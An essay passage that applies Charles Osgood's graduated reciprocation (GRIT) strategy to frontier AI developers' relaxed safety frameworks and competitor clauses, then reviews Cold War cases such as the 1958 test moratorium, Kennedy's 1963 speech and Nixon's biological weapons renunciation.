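# Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) as a way to restore AI safeguards

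## What have AI developers relaxed, and why is it hard for one of them to restore it alone?

Graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT) is a strategy for winding down an arms race without first negotiating a treaty. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed it in 1962 for the United States and the Soviet Union. One side announces a small conciliatory step, takes it without waiting for agreement, and invites the other side to reciprocate. It takes larger steps as the other side does so. Each step is small enough that the side taking it can survive if the other doesn't respond.

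The companies that build the most capable AI models are in a race with some of the same features. They see little of each other's precautions, and at least one of them has loosened its safety promises because of what rivals might do. If they would all rather be careful together, GRIT might offer a way to restore safeguards without any company taking a large risk alone. Whether it can depends first on what the companies have loosened and why one of them doesn't restore it by itself.

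### Frameworks and safeguards

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train AI models at or near the most capable level. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it will apply at each level of capability.

Testing before release is the most familiar safeguard. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This put Astra at the "Critical" level of OpenAI's framework, where stronger protections become mandatory. Other safeguards limit misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic described a design in which a small, cheap model scans users' requests and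 the main model's answers, and passes anything suspicious to a stronger model. Developers also protect a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, since anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders and to require several people to approve access. Delay is also a safeguard, as when OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026.

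Much of a developer's safety framework is voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on legal compliance, states that the company still uses its older Preparedness Framework for purposes that include practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in separate documents. A developer can therefore rewrite much of its safety framework whenever it likes, and competitive pressure falls on that part.

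### Clauses about rivals

A competitor-conditional clause lets a developer weaken a safeguard if a rival proceeds without a comparable one. The plainest example is in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025. OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, then publicly acknowledge the adjustment, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". OpenAI doesn't say more protective than what, but presumably it means than the rival's.

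These conditions have some value, especially the public acknowledgement, but the passage doesn't specify an outside body to check them or a rule for tightening the requirements again once the rival improves.

OpenAI may change this wording. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework after a July security incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still rating Astra under the existing framework and linking to the April 2025 announcement. As of December 2026, the clause stands as quoted unless the new version has replaced it.

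Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, began as a promise that did not mention rivals. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (Anthropic, 2025) still described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. Under the original text, which PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic would therefore have to pause training if its models outgrew its safety procedures. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) announced on 24 February, dropped the pledge to pause.

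Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, calls the difficulty a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one paused while the others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry, and it declines to follow the recommendations alone. These recommendations include security strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to steal model weights.

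In an appendix on competitors Anthropic does bind itself in certain situations:

- If it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If there is strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it does.
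- If a competitor adopts a markedly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

The middle commitment is close to a written offer of reciprocation, but because of the word "all", a single careless rival is enough to keep it from applying. Neither of the commitments to delay applies in the situation that worries people most, when a rival with poor safeguards is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, but that is an intention, which a rival cannot plan around.

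Both commitments to delay depend on a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace its whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates frontier models, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected rather than those it had observed. The commitments may therefore be close to taking effect for the first time. They may still not require a delay, because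 one applies only if the developer has a lead that nobody is about to close, and the other requires proof that everyone else is safe.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have frameworks as well; nothing that follows rests on how theirs treat rivals.

### What the developers have loosened

The record in these documents is too mixed to call a race to the bottom.

Several changes had stated reasons unrelated to competition or to a rival relaxing its own safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic moved its comprehensive tests from every three months to every six (or sooner, after a large enough jump in computing power), saying that frequent testing left too little time for better testing. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard at the time had to stop, saying that the threats it was guarding against did not depend much on employees stealing model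 weights. One can doubt these reasons, and a company under commercial pressure has a strong motive to find them convincing.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision drew more criticism. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had made its mandatory testing for disinformation risk voluntary, and that critics also objected to the clause on rivals. The Decoder noted earlier reports that the company had considerably shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. If those reports are right, OpenAI had already loosened its safeguards in practice, which is more serious than adding a clause it could use later.

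Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is the one documented change here that a developer explained by pointing to its competitors. The change weakened a promise, but according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic lowered none of the protections it already had in place. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi judged that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but granted that saying so openly was more honest than quietly breaking them later. These readings are compatible because Anthropic gave up a constraint on its future conduct, which matters a good deal to a rival trying to predict that conduct.

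Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have invoked its clause. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any adjustment, and its recent announcements describe stronger safeguards, not weaker ones. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, lists safeguards the company has strengthened since July. Anthropic still wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared, one developer pausing while others pressed on without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". This evidence is weak, because an unannounced adjustment would look the same from outside.

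### How a cascade would run

A cascade is a series of relaxations in which each developer that weakens its safeguards gives the next a reason to do the same. In a hypothetical case, companies A, B and C each test a new model for eight weeks before release.

1. A has fallen behind and cuts its testing to four weeks. It says that better tools make this possible. B and C cannot tell whether that is true.
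2. B has a clause like OpenAI's. It concludes that A has released a high-risk model without comparable testing, says so publicly, and goes down to five weeks, still more than A.
3. C had promised to match its competitors for as long as all of them could show strong safety. Now it has doubts about two of them. It regards the promise as lapsed and goes down to four weeks.
4. A's advantage has gone, so it cuts to two weeks. B's clause now allows it three.

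The three companies end up in much the same order as before, with a fraction of the testing, and B and C never broke a written policy. B's clause required that its adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk, but with A's model already on the market, B could argue that its own model added little, and C could argue the same after B. Anthropic calls this reasoning marginal risk analysis in its policy. If the company relies on it while industry-wide risk is high, it must publish how it compares itself with competitors. If the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. These requirements make the argument more awkward to use, but several small increases in risk can still add up to a large one.

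This can happen without bad intentions, and A may have told the truth about its tools. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies and will have to use its judgement. Developers in a race tend to be suspicious when they make that judgement about a rival. The first step may not even be necessary, since Anthropic dropped its pledge in anticipation of a problem it said had not yet occurred.

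### Why the way back is steeper

Suppose B wants to return to eight weeks of testing while the others stay where they are. Cutting its tests saved B time immediately, but restoring them would add five weeks to every release, and most of the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, would go to everybody, including A and C. If the risk comes mainly from the other two, the longer tests may make B only slightly safer.

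The initiator's exposure is what it loses if a step goes unanswered, and there is some evidence of its size. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, but six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. OpenAI also says that its new requirements slow its releases, and Constantin put the compute overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

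Rivals may also misread the move. From outside, a company that delays a model to improve its safety looks much like one whose model is behind schedule. Amodei said that no security incident lay behind his delay, which suggests he expected people to suspect one. Rivals can also dismiss the announcement as marketing and carry on, since customers and recruits like a responsible company. They have more reason to doubt a developer that has already withdrawn one pledge, because they know how long it kept the last one.

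B may also permanently lose customers and engineers while its model is delayed. A business that has rebuilt its software around A's model has little reason to move back when B's is finally released, and engineers who left for a faster-moving company have settled in there.

There is a serious argument against this last point. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had drawn them to Anthropic. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then took more interest in the practice, and he sometimes sees something similar with customers. If he is right, a developer that restores a safeguard may gain staff, which gives its rivals a selfish reason to follow. Although this is one chief executive's account of his own company's merits, the mechanism is believable. It should work better for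 practices that outsiders can see than for, say, the security of model weights. Amodei also grants that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real".

### Two games

Game theorists would ask what each developer wants most. Take two developers, each of which can keep a safeguard or drop it.

In an assurance game, each developer likes it best when both keep the safeguard, but would rather neither keep it than be restrained alone. A developer that doubts its rival therefore drops the safeguard out of fear, and the rival does the same when it sees or merely expects this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer gains by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does. Both still prefer mutual restraint to none, but each would most like to race ahead while the other holds back.

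An assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma can look identical from outside, since in both every developer is unrestrained and regrets it. In an assurance game, each developer would restrain itself if it trusted its rivals to do the same. One developer can build that trust by visibly taking a step that would make little sense if it planned to exploit the others, and a rival that is convinced will want to follow. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a convinced rival has reason to exploit the initiator's temporary slowdown. Something has to deter that, such as a regulator or the prospect of losing the initiator's cooperation later.

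Anthropic writes like a player in an assurance game. It offers to match competitors if all of them are demonstrably careful, and it hopes that such commitments will help avoid an "inadvertent" race to the bottom, which implies that nobody wants the race. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have reason to write the same thing, since sounding cooperative requires no sacrifice. The term "collective action problem" covers both games. Developers may also differ in what they prefer. B and C might each prefer mutual restraint while A would rather exploit it, and then B and C have to worry about A even if they trust each other completely.

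Developers' preferences can also change as the technology does. Under recursive self-improvement, AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same. A six-week lead may then be worth far more than it is when progress is steady, because it could grow instead of fading. A developer that would gladly hold back today if its rivals did might then choose to pull ahead instead. Anthropic's November 2026 finding that AI-driven research is on course to double the pace of progress suggests that this change could come soon.

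## What did Osgood propose?

Osgood, who taught at the University of Illinois, thought the United States and the Soviet Union were in something close to an assurance game, although he didn't use the term. In his view, each side armed largely out of fear and mistook the other's fear for aggression. He traced much of the arms race to the way people think about enemies.

Osgood developed the strategy in the paper *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism* (1959), *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction* (1960), and the book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He was still restating the rules in the 1980s, which is one reason summaries of GRIT differ.

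### An arms race in reverse

In *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind* (1983), Osgood described several habits of mind that feed an arms race. He called the most important one psycho-logic. People find it easier to think thoughts that fit together, so if our side is good, the other side must be bad. Sending troops to a friendly country on the enemy's border then looks acceptable when we do it and wicked when they do. Stress makes this worse because anxious people fall back on their strongest habits just when they need a new idea.

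Psycho-logic also leads people to dismiss good news. Osgood recalled that many Americans in the 1960s could not believe the Soviet Union and China had become enemies, and suspected a Communist trick. People who think this way will explain away a single friendly gesture too.

He nevertheless saw something useful in how quickly each side reacted to the other. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports a talk in which he said that every Cold War move provoked a military reaction and a "mirror image" in the other side's mind, so negotiating disarmament seemed futile. But if the two governments copied each other's hostile moves so readily, they might copy friendly ones too. He pointed to early 1961, when a Soviet gesture over an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane and President Kennedy's repeated assurance that U-2 spy flights had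 stopped softened the tone of editorials in both countries. That is thin evidence, since a change in editorial tone is far from a reduction in arms.

When a government escalates deliberately, it takes graduated steps without asking permission, and each step provokes its rival to answer. Tension rises until one side reaches the limit of the risk it will bear. Osgood kept the unilateral, graduated steps and the provoked answers, and changed only the direction, so that each step lowers tension. Horowitz's *Unilateral Initiatives* quotes the political scientist Mulford Sibley, who reasoned that since nobody had negotiated the arms race, the important question was whether unilateral steps could work as well for peace as they had for war.

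Both governments had already tried conciliatory gestures. Osgood argued in *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) that these had mostly failed because neither government graduated them or continued them as part of a consistent policy. The governments also used the gestures as propaganda, didn't announce them beforehand, and didn't spell out how the other side might reply. Most of Osgood's rules address one of these faults.

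### The ten rules

The list of 1983 begins with the initiator's security.

1. *Keep the capacity to retaliate.* No initiative may leave the country unable to inflict unacceptable damage after a nuclear attack. This capacity is what makes the other risks bearable, because even a badly mistaken guess about the rival is then survivable. Osgood wanted the initiator to keep only the minimum needed for deterrence and to make its retaliatory purpose explicit.
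2. *Keep enough conventional force to meet a conventional attack in kind.* Osgood regarded these forces as the front line of deterrence. He wanted rough parity wherever the two sides faced each other, but parity at a lower level would do. Initiatives should start in the calmest regions and move gradually towards the tensest.
3. *Grade the risk by the reciprocation obtained.* If the rival answers with a genuine step of suitable size, the next initiative can be larger. If it doesn't, the next one carries about the same risk as the last. The initiator therefore takes larger risks only as it gathers evidence that they are safe.
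4. *Vary the kind and place of the steps.* This avoids weakening any one region or branch of the armed forces too far. It also leaves the rival more ways to reply, whereas steady pressure in one place might feel like a threat.

The next rules concern getting an answer.

5. *Show a sincere intention to reduce tension.* Osgood thought that threats and promises produce incompatible reactions, so that each destroys the credibility of the other. He therefore wanted a government to signal a complete change of policy at the start and to control its own officials as tightly as it would in war. A belligerent speech by one general could undo a good deal.
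6. *Announce each step in advance, as part of a stated policy.* Even a friendly move can alarm a rival that doesn't expect it, and a known policy helps the rival interpret it. The opening step must not be large or sudden, because the rival might read it as a loss of nerve and become more aggressive.
7. *Invite an answer without prescribing its form.* The invitation tells the rival, and world opinion, that progress depends on a reply. An exact specification would sound like a demand, with a threat behind it. Osgood also believed that nothing softens an opponent as much as its own voluntary act of reciprocating.

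The remaining rules are meant to prove that the steps are genuine.

8. *Carry out each step on schedule, whatever the rival has or hasn't promised.* A step that waits for a promise is only an offer to bargain. The initiator has to decide whether it can afford the step before announcing it, and after that the decision stands.
9. *Persist for a considerable period, even without an answer.* Osgood compared this to the steady pounding of a nail. Each announced act adds pressure to reciprocate, even if it is minor in itself. He admitted that this rule raised the hackles of most military men.
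10. *Make each step as unambiguous and checkable as possible.* Rivals that distrust each other also keep secrets from each other. Early steps should therefore be ones whose meaning is plain on their face. As suspicion falls, Osgood expected resistance to inspection to fall with it.

Several of these rules rest on an assumption about public opinion. In 1961 Osgood expected a sustained series of steps to bring enough pressure, from inside and outside the rival country, to force it to respond. This is one of the weaker parts of the theory, because the Soviet government could keep much of the news from its citizens, and they could not vote it out.

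The wording changed over time. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), an American magazine, quotes six rules from the 1962 book. One of them, absent from the later ten, is that the rival should be unable to predict the kind, place or time of the next step before it is announced. Osgood presumably wanted to give the rival no time to prepare to dismiss the step or exploit it. Sarah Bidgood, an arms control researcher, notes that the ten criteria he published in 1980 put much more emphasis on protecting the initiator if the other side defects. This change was sensible because generals had to accept the idea.

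He also seems to have changed his view on how much to tell the rival about a suitable reply. In 1961 he complained that governments had not spelled out the possible replies, but by 1983 he was warning against specifying them exactly. The two positions are compatible if the initiator mentions several acceptable replies and insists on none. In his Harvard talk, he also wanted each initiative itself to serve as a template for an equivalent act by the other side.

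Later writers usually shorten the list. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* describes conciliatory moves that are announced beforehand and grow when the rival reciprocates. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), the nuclear policy scholar Matthew Bunn describes steps that are safe because they are small and the initiator can reverse them without major losses if the strategy fails. Reversibility isn't one of Osgood's ten rules, and it can conflict with his call for persistence. A rival that expects the initiator to reverse a step soon has little reason to reciprocate. But a cautious government is much more likely to try a step it can reverse.

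### One step and three replies

Suppose the United States has several bomber bases near the Soviet border. On 1 March it announces that it will close one of them on 1 June, as the first act in a policy of reducing tension. It invites the Soviet Union to respond with some step of its own, and asks foreign journalists to come and watch. The bombers can still reach their targets from elsewhere, so the country's ability to retaliate is intact. (Withdrawing from foreign bases was one of Osgood's own examples.)

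The Soviet Union answers in July by withdrawing a tank division from East Germany and letting Western observers count the trains. This restrains the Soviet Union to a comparable degree, even though a tank division is different from an air base. The United States now announces something larger in a different field. It might make its early-warning system work in both directions, as Osgood also suggested, to show that it doesn't intend to strike first. Osgood imagined the two sides taking turns leading, like dancers, so the Soviet Union may also take the next initiative itself.

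**The Soviet Union ignores the step.** It calls the closure a publicity stunt. The United States closes the base on 1 June anyway, then announces a step of about the same size in another area, perhaps lifting a trade restriction. If the Soviet Union doesn't respond to that either, the United States tries another.

Small losses add up, though. If each unanswered step reduces US military strength by 1 per cent, five of them reduce it by about 5 per cent. The third rule limits the size of each step, and the first two limit the total by setting a level of force below which the country may not go. Within those limits, Osgood didn't specify how many unanswered steps a country should take. His phrase "a considerable period" could mean three steps or thirty. A government would have to choose its own number, and would probably be wise to keep it secret from the rival.

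**The Soviet Union exploits the step.** It moves troops towards the country that hosted the base and demands concessions. The United States has kept enough conventional force to resist, and under the second rule it should respond at the level of the attack. It should also stop making reductions in that region. But the 1962 book says the initiator should persist despite tension-raising events elsewhere, so the United States would continue taking small steps in other places.

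Osgood's rules are hard to apply here. Washington would see American reinforcements for the host country as defensive, but psycho-logic predicts that Moscow would see them as a threat, and Osgood said that threats ruin the credibility of promises. GRIT would be safer if the initiator stated once, calmly, at the start, what it would do if another nation took advantage of its restraint. Horowitz describes a separate policy, a unilateral arms limitation system, in which a nation often publishes such a warning. Osgood's ten rules include no equivalent, apart from making the purpose of the nuclear force explicit.

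### How GRIT compares with the alternatives

| Strategy | First move | After a hostile reply |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT | Take a small, announced step and invite an answer | Defend against the attack, but keep offering steps of about the same size |
| Gradualism | Make limited gestures that require no answer | Accept the small loss and hold back larger measures |
| Tit for tat | Cooperate | Retaliate in the next round, and cooperate again once the rival does |
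| Negotiated agreement | Propose terms, but give up nothing yet | Withhold the proposed concessions |
| Unconditional disarmament | Dismantle the armed forces, or at least the nuclear ones | Continue, with little left to fight with |

Tit for tat is a strategy from game theory in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Anatol Rapoport, the subject of Kopelman's *Tit for Tat and Beyond*, submitted it to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It won them, and Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984).

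Like tit for tat, GRIT rewards good behaviour with more of the same. The two differ most when a conflict is already under way. A tit-for-tat player answers a hostile move with another, so two such players can retaliate indefinitely, even if the first hostile move was an accident. A GRIT initiator makes a friendly move after a hostile one and explains why, which gives the rival a chance to break the pattern. This is a disadvantage against a determined exploiter. Tit for tat loses only the first round, whereas GRIT loses a little with every step until the initiator gives up.

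The sociologist Amitai Etzioni developed a related strategy, gradualism, in the same period. It opens with a series of limited gestures that require nothing in return, because their purpose is to establish communication and some trust. Osgood invited the rival to reciprocate at every step from the start, though he didn't make his steps conditional on an answer either. But a rival can ignore a gesture without embarrassment if no reply was invited, and is less likely to mistake it for a demand. Etzioni called his approach "maximum gain, minimum regret". He saw arms control as an interim step that was useful for freezing the build-up but incomplete without the eventual abolition of the weapons.

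Negotiation protects both sides better than GRIT does, because neither has to give anything up until the other has agreed to do the same, but it can be very slow. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Four Approaches to the Arms Race* (1981), American and Soviet negotiators spent seven years on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, and the United States had still not ratified it in May 1981. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought it would have only a "nominal" effect on American plans. Worse, the Carter administration had committed itself to the new MX missile partly to improve the treaty's prospects. Negotiation was difficult partly because the two arsenals were hard to compare. The United States had better bombers and submarines, while the Soviet Union had the stronger land-based missile force. Negotiators have to agree on how much one kind of weapon counts against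 another, whereas in GRIT each side can choose a step that it finds acceptable.

Unlike a treaty, GRIT doesn't produce binding limits. Osgood didn't present it as a replacement for negotiation. He called it "more like courtship than marriage" and hoped it would supply the momentum that formal talks lacked.

Critics most often confuse GRIT with unconditional disarmament. Horowitz defines this as one side rapidly dismantling all its forces, or at least all its nuclear weapons, whatever the opponent does. Advocates of unconditional disarmament expected the other side to follow, and they thought disarming was less dangerous than continuing the build-up. If they were wrong about the other side, they could do little about it afterwards. Osgood's first two rules exclude this policy.

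### Does it reward an aggressor?

Critics worry that a conciliatory state may strengthen its adversary and lead it to misjudge the state's resolve. The political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, quoted in Spangler's *Force and accommodation in world politics* (1991), described this as a central dilemma of international relations. They were writing about conciliation generally, but the concern clearly applies to GRIT, which requires the initiator to keep making concessions to a rival that has offered nothing.

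Osgood replied that every policy in the nuclear age involves risk, including doing nothing while tension is high. With GRIT, he wrote, "the risk comes in small packages". A rival that accepts a concession without returning it still faces a country that can destroy it.

This answers the fear of strengthening the adversary fairly well, but it does less to answer the fear of seeming to lack resolve. After five unanswered steps, a rival could conclude that a sixth will come even if it does nothing. Osgood's best available reply is that a rival must reciprocate to get larger steps. But that will not tempt a rival that is content with small ones, or one that expects to win the race outright.

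A more fundamental criticism is that Osgood misunderstood what drives an arms race. Horowitz sympathized with unilateral initiatives and thought them more realistic than their critics supposed, but he concluded that the Cold War was a conflict of national interests that better feelings could not remove. He added that initiatives might even increase fear among workers whose jobs depended on making weapons. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Rivals, But No "Race"*, denied that American planners had systematically overestimated future Soviet forces and built more weapons as a result. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American institute critical of nuclear restraint, rejects the whole action-reaction model of arms races and its corollary that if the United States stops building, its opponents will stop too.

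Wohlstetter's point is narrower than it appears, because Osgood was chiefly concerned with motives, and planners can count a rival's missiles correctly and still be wrong about why it built them. The Institute's objection is fundamental, because GRIT cannot work unless rivals have some tendency to answer restraint with restraint. In game theory terms, Osgood needed the superpowers to be in an assurance game, or at least to have some reason to behave as if they were.

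Bidgood cites a warning by another scholar, Wheeler, that GRIT cannot by itself ensure that parties who prove trustworthy on small matters will remain so on large ones. Under Osgood's third rule, the steps grow as trust grows, so the reward for cheating grows too. A patient rival could reciprocate honestly for years, then defect when the initiator offered something worth taking.

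## What happened when Cold War governments tried it?

No Cold War government said it was following Osgood's rules, but several took conciliatory steps before they had a treaty and then waited to see what the other side would do. *Arms Control without Treaties* (1998), by former arms control negotiator George Bunn and professor of international history David Holloway, reviewed the main American and Soviet attempts since Stalin's death in 1953. It found that most of the steps that the other side answered used conditional reciprocity, in which the initiator acts only if, or only for as long as, the rival does something specific in return. A GRIT step doesn't wait for a promise, so a successful conditional step is only partial evidence for GRIT.

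### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific spread radioactive fallout over a wide area, and public protests against testing grew over the following years. In March 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to Soviet tests but reserved the right to resume if the other nuclear powers kept testing. They kept testing over the summer, and the Soviet Union resumed in the autumn. By early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped. President Eisenhower made the American halt explicitly conditional on the absence of Soviet tests.

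The halt lasted almost three years. Both governments said publicly that it was meant to help them negotiate a comprehensive test ban, but the talks stalled because they distrusted each other and disagreed about inspections inside each other's territory. Meanwhile France, which was not part of the arrangement, began testing in 1960. In August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, citing the French tests as justification. President Kennedy resumed American tests soon afterwards and gave the Soviet decision as one of his reasons.

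The French tests were probably at least partly a pretext, since the Soviet Union had tolerated them for a year and a half. But they show how easily a third country can disrupt restraint between two others.

The moratorium met few of Osgood's rules. Both governments announced their steps, but each prescribed exactly what the other had to do, and neither planned a next step. A government following GRIT could have responded to a disappointment by keeping its next initiative small. With no next initiative planned in 1961, the only choice was whether to test. Because Eisenhower and Khrushchev had each made his own restraint conditional on the other's, a single announcement was enough to end restraint on both sides.

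It is also unclear how much the two governments were responding to each other. Both faced protests about the same fallout, and each might have paused testing for a while even if the other had done nothing.

### Kennedy's speech and the summer of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, Kennedy set out what he called a strategy of peace. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union, and announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not.

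The Soviet government responded quickly. It turned off its radio jammers so that its citizens could hear the speech on Voice of America, and *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text, according to Russia Matters. Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days, the two governments had agreed to install a hotline between their capitals. Khrushchev also accepted a limited test ban in principle, which Bunn and Holloway describe as a major concession from his long-held position. By the end of July, negotiators had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

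Etzioni, the proponent of gradualism, studied this exchange in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). He concluded that it had worked, at least in the short run, because the Soviet Union answered American steps in proportion. In passages quoted by the Clinton St. Quarterly, he also explained why it stopped that autumn. The Soviet Union had begun to offer initiatives of its own, and Washington had to answer them or spoil the new mood. Public hopes for further measures were high, West Germany was objecting more and more bitterly, and an election year was close. Etzioni thought the American government feared that "it could lose control of the experiment".

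If Etzioni is right, the difficulty in 1963 was that the rival responded more warmly than the initiator wanted. Osgood's rules don't help much when the initiating government would rather not have its steps reciprocated. Critics of GRIT usually worry instead that the rival will ignore a step or take advantage of it.

Etzioni's account may end too early. Matthew Bunn of the Belfer Center, George Bunn's son, points out that the exchange continued under President Johnson. The two governments froze military budgets and cut production of nuclear warhead material. The Soviet Union withdrew about 20,000 troops from East Germany, and the United States withdrew about 14,000 from West Germany. These steps were conditional and followed private talks. They gradually stopped after Khrushchev lost power in October 1964 and the Vietnam War escalated the next year.

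How much of this did the speech cause? There are at least two other candidates.

One is the Cuban missile crisis, which had brought the two countries close to nuclear war eight months earlier. It gave both leaders a strong reason to want better relations, and they had traded concessions to end it, so reciprocity had begun before the speech. In an unwritten deal, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that American missiles would leave Turkey after Soviet missiles had left Cuba, provided that Moscow kept the arrangement secret.

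The other is diplomacy, which meant the speech was hardly a surprise to Khrushchev. He and Kennedy had been exchanging private letters, and American University's *Norman Cousins* relates that Cousins, a magazine editor, had acted as a go-between. Kennedy's staff had also consulted Moscow informally about the speech. The speech announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow.

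Still, neither the crisis nor the private contacts had produced a treaty by June. Negotiators had returned to the comprehensive ban after the crisis and had failed again over inspections. The speech may have made it easier for Khrushchev to move. According to Sachs, in *How JFK Moved the World Towards Peace*, he told the American envoy Averell Harriman that it was the finest by an American president since Roosevelt, though one would expect a compliment at that moment. But the limited treaty also avoided the dispute over inspections, because it left underground testing legal and each side could detect tests elsewhere with its own instruments.

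Most likely, the crisis supplied the motive, Kennedy learned through private contacts that a friendly step would be welcome, and the speech gave both leaders a public occasion to act. On this account, the unilateral initiative mattered, but less than Etzioni thought.

It is also unclear whether Kennedy was trying out Osgood's idea. Matthew Bunn writes that the president knew Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed twice in the guide to Kennedy's papers, once as a copy sent by a man in Michigan, but this does not show that Kennedy saw it. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he had not heard of GRIT at the time and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

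### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did not make this depend on what the Soviet Union did, although he backed a British proposal for a treaty. The Soviet Union had insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to deal with biological weapons separately. Both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972.

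On paper, this was a better result than Kennedy's. In under three years, an unconditional step had led to a Soviet concession and then to a treaty banning a whole class of weapons. But the treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet government cheated on a large scale. In the early 1970s it expanded its biological weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments grasped the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

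Osgood's third rule, on grading the risk, depends on the initiator being able to recognise reciprocation, and in 1972 the United States could not. If Nixon had planned a series of increasingly large steps, the Soviet signature would have looked like a reason to take the next one.

The American step was hard to check as well. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon and assumed the Americans were hiding their programme better. Osgood's psycho-logic predicts a reaction close to this. Soviet officials may have had other reasons to continue their own programme, but an American invitation to inspect the closed plants might at least have made it harder to believe that the Americans were hiding one.

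The United States lost little by this deception, because Nixon had given up weapons for which it had little military use and had kept its nuclear forces. Osgood was right here to insist on a secure capacity to retaliate. But this also meant that Nixon sacrificed little by giving up the weapons. He had a good reason to do so even if the Soviet Union did nothing, because he wanted to discourage smaller countries from acquiring a cheap weapon of mass destruction. A step that serves the initiator's own interests so well is safe, but it gives a suspicious rival very little evidence of the initiator's intentions.

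### Gorbachev's test halt and his troop cuts

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985 and started making offers almost at once. *Personality, Unilateralism, or Bullying* (Schneider, Widmer and Ruloff, 1993) lists 21 Soviet announcements between April 1985 and April 1989 that could have belonged to a GRIT strategy. They include a freeze on deploying medium-range missiles in Europe, a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000 and an end to making chemical weapons.

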